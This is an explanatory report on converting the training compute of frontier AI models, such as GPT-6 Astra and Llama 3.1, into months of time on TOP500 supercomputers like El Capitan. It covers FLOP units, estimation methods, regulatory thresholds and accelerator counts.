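# Converting frontier AI training runs into supercomputer time

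## What is being converted, and in what units

The usual measure of an AI model's training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carried out to produce the model. The research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest figure in a database that Our World in Data summarised in December 2026. Few people can picture a number that large. One way to give it a scale is to work out how many months El Capitan, the highest-ranked supercomputer in the United States, would need to train a similar model if Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used the whole machine for nothing else.

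Counting chips gives only a rough comparison between a training run and a supercomputer. LLNL's *Reference Systems* lists about 45,000 processors of the kind used in AI training, in a machine the laboratory bought for large-scale simulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 such chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. But the two sets of chips differ in make and speed, and no computer runs at full speed all the time, so a usable conversion has to start from the number of operations performed.

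### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP measure work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. Larger units of speed are the teraflop/s (10^12 FLOP/s), the petaflop/s (10^15) and the exaflop/s (10^18). Dividing the work by the speed gives the time.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "exaflops", which writers use for both a speed and an amount of work. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) uses it for a speed, defining an exaflop as a quintillion calculations per second. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an amount of work, putting the training of one very large model at "120 million exaflops of computation",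 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who took that figure for a speed would conclude that the training required a machine about 55 million times as fast as LineShine, the fastest on the current list.

The spelling "FLOPs" does not reliably show whether a figure is a number of operations or a speed. The guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) reserves "FLOPs" for a count of operations, but the chip maker AMD uses "PFLOPs" for a chip's speed on a specification page. The Oxford English Dictionary defines FLOP as an operation per second, while Chambers defines it as an operation.

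The forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* proposes writing FLOP for the work and FLOP/s for the speed. The replies include a mix-up in which someone had compared the speed of the human brain directly with the total computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Another commenter calculated that, on the numbers given, the training had taken as much computation as a brain performs in about 100 days. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing, doubted that the abbreviation was the only cause of the confusion. He wrote that readers often mistook his figures for training compute for a measure of performance, partly because they did not understand what the figures measured.

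### What the machines do

A language model consists mainly of parameters, which are adjustable numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. Training runs text through them as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the forward pass, the computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers and multiplies these by one matrix after another to predict the next token. In the backward pass, it works back through the same matrices to find how changing each parameter would have improved the prediction. It then adjusts the parameters slightly and starts on the next batch of text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, counts two FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and four for the backward pass, which needs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. Almost all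 of the work is therefore matrix multiplication, which suits large machines. Doubling the width of two square matrices increases the arithmetic needed to multiply them eightfold but the data only fourfold, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

The chips that do this arithmetic are accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* describes a GPU for machine learning as essentially a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, with fast memory attached. The reference page *peak FLOPS* calculates the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 from its design. The chip has 528 matrix units, each performing 1,024 FLOP per clock tick, and runs at 1.83 billion ticks a second, which gives about 989 teraflop/s. Training never reaches that speed because it doesn't keep every unit busy at every tick.

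The 989 teraflop/s figure also applies only to BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Scientific simulation generally relies on FP64, which has 64 bits and about 16 significant decimal digits. BF16 has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits, enough for two or three significant decimal digits. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) explains the format's benefits for Google's chips. The area of a multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of digit bits, so a BF16 multiplier takes up about an eighth as much silicon as a 32-bit one, and many more fit on a chip. There is also less data to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of digits because they are much more sensitive to the range of a number than to its precision, and BF16 has the same range as the 32-bit format. Google's chips still add up the products in 32 bits.

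AMD lists the peak matrix speed of the MI300A, the accelerator in El Capitan, as 122.6 teraflop/s in FP64, 980.6 in BF16 and 1,960 in the 8-bit format FP8. The chip's peak speed is therefore about eight times higher in BF16 than in FP64, and about sixteen times higher in FP8, so a speed given without its number format is of little use for the conversion.

The best-known supercomputer speeds are FP64 speeds from the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful systems published every June and November. It ranks systems by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that solves a huge system of linear equations in FP64. LineShine, in Shenzhen, led the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflop/s, and El Capitan came second with 1.809 (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER Booster followed, in the same order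 as in June, when they were listed at 1.353, 1.012 and 1.000 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*). El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, a version of the benchmark that does most of its arithmetic in shorter formats.

### Months of work and months of a machine

A 30-day month has 30 × 24 × 3,600 = 2.592 × 10^6 seconds. A computer that performs 10^18 FLOP in each of them does

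10^18 × 2.592 × 10^6 = 2.592 × 10^24 FLOP

in the month. This amount of work is one exaflop/s-month. It resembles the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time and which also measures a quantity. A machine running at two exaflop/s gets through an exaflop/s-month in 15 days, and one running at half an exaflop/s takes 60. On Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-6 Astra took about 363 exaflop/s-months.

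One exaflop/s-month equals 30,000 petaflop/s-days, an earlier unit that suited the systems of the time. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* used petaflop/s-days to compare well-known AI systems in 2018. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used the same unit and gave its value as 10^15 × 24 × 3,600 = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, needed less than a hundredth of a petaflop/s-day, while GPT-6 Astra works out to nearly 11 million.

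A system-month is 30 days of one named supercomputer, with the whole machine in use. An exaflop/s-month is a fixed amount of work, but the work done in a system-month depends on the machine and on how well the training software runs on it. The 363 exaflop/s-months for GPT-6 Astra are therefore not equivalent to 363 months of El Capitan. Dividing 363 by El Capitan's 1.809 exaflop/s does not give the right number of system-months either, because that speed is for FP64 arithmetic and developers train models in shorter number formats.

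### The formula

To get from training compute to system-months, divide the work in the run by the useful work that the machine does in a month:

**system-months = C / (N × p × U × A × 2.592 × 10^6)**

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of accelerators in the system.
- p is the peak speed of each accelerator, in FLOP/s, for the number format used in training.
- U is the model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of that peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic while the run is going.
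- A is the availability, the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress that is kept.

N × p is the peak speed of the whole machine. Multiplying by U gives the actual training speed, and multiplying by A accounts for the hours lost to breakdowns and other stoppages. The last factor is the number of seconds in the month.

A hypothetical machine with 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, has a total peak of 10 exaflop/s. If training uses 40% of that peak and 90% of calendar time is productive, the machine's effective rate is 3.6 exaflop/s. A run of 10^26 FLOP, or 38.6 exaflop/s-months, would then take 38.6 / 3.6 = 10.7 months. Because the formula only multiplies and divides, an error in any one term changes the answer by the same factor. For example, halving utilisation to 20% would double the time to more than 21 months.

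Engineers have long planned runs in much this way. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates training times from the number of GPUs and each GPU's speed in tests, which already combines p and U. It estimates 34 days for a model the size of GPT-3 on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips at 140 teraflop/s each, and 84 days for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 chips.

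The calculation also works in reverse, from machine time to operations. The AlexNet paper reported that training took five to six days on two GPUs. OpenAI multiplied the number of GPUs by their peak speed, by 5.5 days and by an assumed utilisation of 33% to get 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the operations in the network directly gave 0.0054. The two estimates are much closer than the factor of two or three that OpenAI was aiming for.

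### Who uses such conversions

Forecasters use these conversions to judge whether a run of a given size is feasible and what the developer would have to give up for it, which a FLOP count alone does not show. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who says a run of 10^27 FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, would have taken at least 200,000 GPUs at a time when OpenAI had perhaps 500,000. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

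People who want governments to pay for AI computing also use the conversion to show what publicly owned machines could do. Dash and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, compared their 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP with the capacity of Frontier, the laboratory's own supercomputer, and tested how much of the machine's speed they could use to train such a model. They did not train one to completion. In a later addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI suggested that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming more expensive as its computing needs grew.

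Regulators set thresholds in FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is presumed to be general-purpose, according to *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the law firm WilmerHale's summary of the official guidelines. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. A machine training at a steady one exaflop/s would reach the lower threshold in about 28 hours and the upper one in just under four months. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-6 Astra is 94 times the upper threshold.

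Because a legal duty depends on the number of operations, it matters how providers calculate that number. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned a study of this from outside researchers, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The annex to the Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) sets out two approaches, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the same two approaches. The first estimates operations from the chips and how long they ran, and the second counts them from the model's design and the amount of training data.

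## Step 1: estimate the operations the training run took

The first term in the conversion formula is C, the training compute, which the developers of leading models usually keep secret. Analysts estimate it in one of three ways. They count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed, multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or infer it from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, prefers the count whenever the details are available. A hardware estimate usually depends on a guess at utilisation. *Estimation* uses benchmark scores when a developer has disclosed very little.

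### Counting from the model's size and data

For a language model, the count comes down to one formula:

**C = 6 × P × D**

P is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training. Researchers often call this the 6ND rule, with N for parameters, but this report uses P because N already stands for the number of accelerators in the conversion formula.

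The 6 is the sum of the 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass and the 4 in the backward pass. A layer that turns a list of n numbers into m numbers has a table of n × m parameters, and the forward pass uses each in one multiplication and about one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many operations because it computes two results for each layer. It computes how the error depends on each parameter, to adjust the parameters, and how the error depends on each input, to carry the calculation back to the previous layer.

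Meta published both of the figures needed for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, which comes to about 15 exaflop/s-months. D includes repeats, so a developer that trains on the same trillion tokens twice counts two trillion.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts add no operations for that token, so P includes only the active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters but used 288 billion for each token. With 30 trillion tokens of training data, the rule gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's preliminary estimate, made while Meta was still training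 the model. Using all two trillion parameters would give 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times too much.

The rule leaves out the work a language model's attention layers do to compare each token with other tokens in the same text. These comparisons involve no parameters, and the number of operations they take depends on the length of the text. In a standard design, a layer that represents each token by w numbers has about 12w² parameters, which take 24w² FLOP per token in the forward pass. Comparing the token with L others adds about 4Lw FLOP, so the omitted work is L/(6w) of the work counted. For a model with a width of 16,384 and texts of 8,192 tokens, that is about 8%. With texts of 131,072 tokens, the omitted work would exceed the work counted. The error over a whole run is usually small, because developers generally do most of their pretraining (the long initial phase of learning to predict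 text) on shorter texts and leave the very long ones to a late stage.

The factor of 6 also omits recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and have the chips calculate them again. This can add up to one more forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter per token. MFU also excludes this repeated work, so an analyst who includes it in C but not in the utilisation figure will overstate the training time by up to a third.

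The rule can also overestimate the operations for small models. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying the model's 210 million parameters by 6 and by its 7.5 billion training tokens gives 9.5 × 10^18, more than a third higher. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in the tables that convert words into lists of numbers, because the computer only looks up entries in those tables and does almost no arithmetic with them. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables are a tiny share of the parameters.

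### Counting from the chips

When a developer has published the hardware but not the size of the model or the data, the estimate is:

**C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation**

Epoch AI works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 days of work by single Nvidia V100 chips but not the number format. The researchers assumed a 16-bit format, in which the V100's peak is 125 teraflop/s, and a utilisation of 30%:

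C = 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Assuming utilisation of 30–50%, the typical range for large language models, that uncertainty alone changes the estimate by less than a factor of two. Not knowing the number format can add more uncertainty. MedBERT's developers trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the precision or whether they used the chip's matrix units, so the highest estimate is about four times the lowest.

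The hardware method suits GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI has not disclosed the number of parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. However, reports of the number of chips conflict. PC Gamer describes the "100K+" that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for the model as a number of server racks. Each of those racks holds 72 GPUs, so a literal reading would mean more than seven million chips. Greg Brockman's statement and the article's own headline give about 100,000 GPUs. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, 吕 (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate data centre in Texas. The number therefore may not apply to the later stages of training.

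The number of chips still allows a rough check of Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's chips in these racks each have a dense BF16 peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10^20 FLOP/s and reach that total in 109 days. That is a plausible length for a training run, so the estimate is compatible with the number of chips, but so is a smaller total from a shorter run.

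### Inferring from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores when it has little other information. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the point on the curve that matches the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed, and reads off the compute. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks for which Epoch has a score for that model.

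A test of the method removed models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimated each from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with a known value of 3.8 × 10^25, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24, compared with 1.0 × 10^24.

These errors come from models of roughly the same generation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same scores from less computation, so a newer model can seem to have used more than it did. The researchers tried to limit the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. They gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models they estimated this way. They also excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation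 before they answer. That computation raises their scores but is not part of training. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so the method is of little use for the newest ones.

### How precise the estimates are

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the entries in its database, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval:

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
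| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reported the figures, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | Several details are ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | The analyst had to assume the hardware or the training time |

The label covers parameters and data as well as compute, and it reflects whichever of the three is least certain. The documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because the researchers have only second-hand information about its hardware and training time. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of 31 either way gives a range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 0.25 to 250 exaflop/s-months.

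The European Commission's 2025 guidelines require far more precision. A provider may estimate the operations from hardware use or with the 6ND rule, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider can meet that standard because it has records of the chips, the running time and the data, while an outside analyst has to guess at some of them.

### What belongs in the count

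Developers pretrain a modern language model and then post-train it. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it towards the attempts that score highly. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) defines a final training run as all the pretraining and post-training of one particular model. The definition excludes small-scale experiments, models that were trained but never released, and other research. It also suits a conversion into supercomputer time, which is meant to show how long a machine would need to produce the model once its developer knew how to make it.

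The excluded work took most of the spending on computing for research and development at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, including about $500 million on the final runs of released models. The final runs' share of operations was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments use chips less efficiently, with time lost to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Converting OpenAI's whole research programme would still give several times as many system-months as converting only its released models.

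The choice of boundary can even reverse which of two models used more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning techniques then let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In the article's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new techniques could match one with $200 million of pretraining.

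OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, post-training data and time than OpenAI had, with Anthropic ahead of it in coding. OpenAI instead chose a smaller model and scaled up the post-training as far as it could. Transformer estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models.

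Over the same period, OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion a year to about $9 billion. Epoch AI therefore thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. Its researchers also predicted that GPT-6's training run would be larger than GPT-4.5's, and the later estimate for GPT-6 Astra matches their prediction.

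The benchmark method also underestimates the training compute of any model that performs poorly for its size, as many people thought GPT-4.5 did. It had put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. But in the GPT-5 article, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training to have cost only slightly less than that of xAI's Grok 4, at around $500 million. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a similar cost suggests that GPT-4.5 took several times the benchmark figure.

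Continued pretraining also complicates the count. A developer can take an existing model, train it on more text and release the result under a new version number. The count for the new version includes the original pretraining, because a supercomputer starting from scratch would have to do that work too. But adding up the figures for several versions built on the same model counts the original pretraining more than once. Denain and Wu count it only once in their company totals.

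It is less clear how to count synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another), so two careful analysts could reach different totals for the same model. Epoch AI asks whether the total for a small model should include the training of the larger model that wrote its data, and leaves the question open. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts generating synthetic data toward a model's training compute, alongside pretraining and fine-tuning.

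### Estimates for well-known models

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five models. GPT-4 is there for history, and the other four show how much the evidence varies.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Exaflop/s-months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8 | Hardware and training time, from second-hand reports (Epoch AI) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 15 | Published parameters and tokens (Epoch AI) |
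| Grok 3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 177 | Training time, available hardware and company statements (Epoch AI) |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 193 | Central figure only (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | about 9.4 × 10^26 | 363 | Central figure only (Our World in Data) |

Among the models for which Epoch AI has an estimate, GPT-6 Astra has the highest, at nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI had described as the largest known run. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. However, Our World in Data points out that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI considers notable have no estimate, and many of those are among the newest leading models.

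Epoch AI adds up operations without adjusting for number format, so an FP8 operation counts the same as a BF16 one, even though chips perform FP8 operations faster.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic is absent from that top seven, and comments by its co-founder Sam McCandlish suggest that most of its models do not belong there. He wrote on X on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's Claude models. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. McCandlish said that the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

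On the same day as the statement, another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed in a further post that his figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining.

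The claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so one or more could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. It doesn't cover models Anthropic has not released, and it gives no figure for any particular model. The 10^26 FLOP ceiling converts to 38.6 exaflop/s-months, about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Two leading models from the same year can therefore differ ninefold or more in supercomputer time, so it makes little sense to convert "a frontier model" without naming one.

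Anthropic had earlier made a narrower disclosure to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. It told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, March 2025). Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments about the cost to place Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and later made a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the larger Claude Opus 4.

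McCandlish says the figures are low because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. As AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up further without much larger training runs. A regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP can therefore miss capable models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on large AI developers, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently (IT之家).

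Forecasters had to revise their guesses. In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of the size of frontier models, explained how the disclosure changed them. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, on a model with 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. The 6ND rule reproduces the total:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

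The new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 operations, about a quarter of the earlier guess. Nesov also now assumes that Anthropic trained in BF16, in which an H100 runs at half its FP8 speed. The hardware guess therefore fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

Nesov's revised guess also had to fit the price Anthropic charges for the model, which has to cover the cost of running it. That cost depends partly on the number of active parameters. A smaller model at the same price would imply an implausibly high profit margin unless the chips also ran less efficiently than Nesov had assumed, so Nesov lowered the efficiency too. Other combinations of model size and efficiency would also fit.

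Nesov read "most" as allowing Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. The models below 10^26 FLOP would then probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Nesov also lowered the forecast for a larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in FP8 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16, or from about 2,300 exaflop/s-months to about 580.

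Others in the thread were more concerned about international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that nobody could exploit them without a cluster large enough for inspectors to watch. backslashN worried that if leading models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

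Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer training methods are three times as efficient, a developer using them would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successor, Fable 5.2.

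## Step 2: find the peak speed a ranked supercomputer offers for training

The next two terms in the conversion formula are N, the number of accelerators in the machine, and p, the peak speed of each one. The TOP500 list gives neither directly, but it has enough information to work out N, and chip makers publish p. The top ten systems were the same in November 2026 as in June (TOP500, 2026), so the June table still describes them.

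### Reading an entry

El Capitan's entry in the table from TOP500 (2026) contains the following:

| Column | El Capitan | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2 | Position in order of Rmax |
| System | HPE Cray EX255a; 24-core AMD EPYC CPU; MI300A accelerator; Slingshot-11 network | The model of machine and its main parts |
| Cores | 11,340,000 | CPU cores plus the compute units of the GPUs |
| Rmax | 1,809.00 petaflop/s | Speed measured on HPL |
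| Rpeak | 2,821.10 petaflop/s | Theoretical FP64 peak |
| Power | 29,685 kW | Electricity use |

The conversion needs only the system and cores columns. News reports quote Rmax and Rpeak, but both give the wrong peak speed for training.

### What Rpeak and Rmax measure

Rpeak is calculated from the machine's design. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as the number of full-precision additions and multiplications the hardware can complete in a given time, a limit no program can exceed. LineShine is a simple example because it has only one kind of chip, a 304-core processor called the LX2. In *ISC'26 recap*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood (2026) traced the processor's rated speed to 128 FP64 operations per core per clock tick. At 1.55 billion ticks a second, 304 cores reach 60.3 teraflop/s. The machine's 45,360 processors together reach 2.736 exaflop/s, which is the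 Rpeak in the list.

Rmax is the speed the machine reached on HPL, which solves n equations in n unknowns using a large-scale version of the elimination taught at school. The program subtracts multiples of one equation from all the others to remove one unknown, then repeats this on the remaining equations. Removing an unknown from m equations takes about m² multiplications and m² subtractions. Adding up 2m² for every m from n down to 1 gives about (2/3)n³ operations.

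Before removing each unknown, the program finds the equation in which that unknown has the largest coefficient and moves that equation to the top. This step, called partial pivoting, keeps the program from dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The program also removes unknowns in blocks, usually of 32 to 256, so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication. The whole procedure, called LU factorisation, produces two triangular matrices, L and U, from which the program can find the unknowns with little further work.

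Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, collects the Linpack results for the TOP500. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives n as 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. The matrix alone would have filled about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The run took 16,181 seconds, or four and a half hours, according to Lockwood. The speed follows from those two numbers:

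(2/3) × 37,647,359³ / 16,181 = 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The whole run came to 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 26,000 times as much.

Dividing Rmax by Rpeak gives the share of the theoretical speed that HPL reached on each of the five exascale systems, those that exceed or equal one exaflop/s on the benchmark:

| System | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax / Rpeak |
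|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| JUPITER Booster | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* explains that these shares are high for a real program because the problem is very regular. But they are a poor guide to which machine is most efficient, because Rpeak does not cover the same hardware on every machine. El Capitan's Rpeak is 62.7 teraflop/s per accelerator. That is close to the 61.3 teraflop/s AMD lists for the chip's vector units, which process lists of numbers, and about half the 122.6 teraflop/s it lists for the matrix units. El Capitan's share would fall from 64% to about 33% if its Rpeak included the matrix units, as LineShine's does.

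### Why both are the wrong speed to divide by

Rmax is an FP64 speed, so it can be far below the peak speed a machine offers for training, even though HPL and AI training both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. El Capitan's BF16 peak is about 24 times its Rmax, so treating Rmax as the machine's peak would make a training run look about 24 times too long.

The ratio varies between systems because chip designers divide the silicon between number formats in different ways. It is about 11 for Frontier and only 5 for LineShine, so multiplying every system's Rmax by 24 would give wrong results. Rmax already includes the losses of a real program, so multiplying it by the utilisation term, U, would count those losses twice and still give a speed for the wrong number format.

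The right figure for N × p is the dense BF16 peak, the number of accelerators multiplied by the BF16 speed of each.

### From cores to accelerators

A GPU's circuits come in repeated blocks, which AMD calls compute units, and the cores column counts each block as one core. It adds the CPU cores to the total. The data sheet for the MI300A from AMD (2025) lists 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units in each package, so El Capitan's entry has

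11,340,000 / (24 + 228) = 45,000 accelerators.

At 980.6 teraflop/s each in BF16, they have a combined peak of 44.1 exaflop/s.

Frontier has separate CPUs and GPUs, so it is easier to count nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine. Each node has one 64-core CPU and four MI250X accelerators. An MI250X has 220 compute units, according to ASBIS's *AMD Delivers Leadership Portfolio of Data Center AI Solutions*, a distributor's copy of an AMD announcement. The calculation is

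9,066,176 / (64 + 4 × 220) = 9,604 nodes,

or 38,416 accelerators. The comparison page *AMD Instinct MI300A vs AMD Instinct MI250X Full Specs* lists the MI250X at 383 teraflop/s in BF16, for a total of 14.7 exaflop/s.

This step requires the same two facts about the other machines' chips. An Aurora node has two 52-core CPUs and six Intel GPUs with 128 cores each. JUPITER and the Swiss system Alps use Nvidia's GH200, which joins a 72-core CPU to an H100-generation GPU with 132 compute units. Microsoft's cloud system, Eagle, has two 48-core CPUs and eight H100s per node. HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, has the same chips as El Capitan, and Eni's HPC6 has the same chips as Frontier.

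| System (rank) | Cores counted | Accelerators | BF16 speed of each (teraflop/s) | Dense BF16 peak (exaflop/s) | Multiple of Rmax | FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (1) | 304 per chip | 45,360 LX2 | 241 | 10.9 | 5 | No |
| El Capitan (2) | 24 + 228 per chip | 45,000 MI300A | 981 | 44.1 | 24 | Yes |
| Frontier (3) | 64 + 4 × 220 per node | 38,416 MI250X | 383 | 14.7 | 11 | No |
| Aurora (4) | 104 + 6 × 128 per node | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 839 | 53.5 at most | 53 at most | No |
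| JUPITER Booster (5) | 72 + 132 per chip | 23,536 GH200 | 989 | 23.3 | 23 | Yes |
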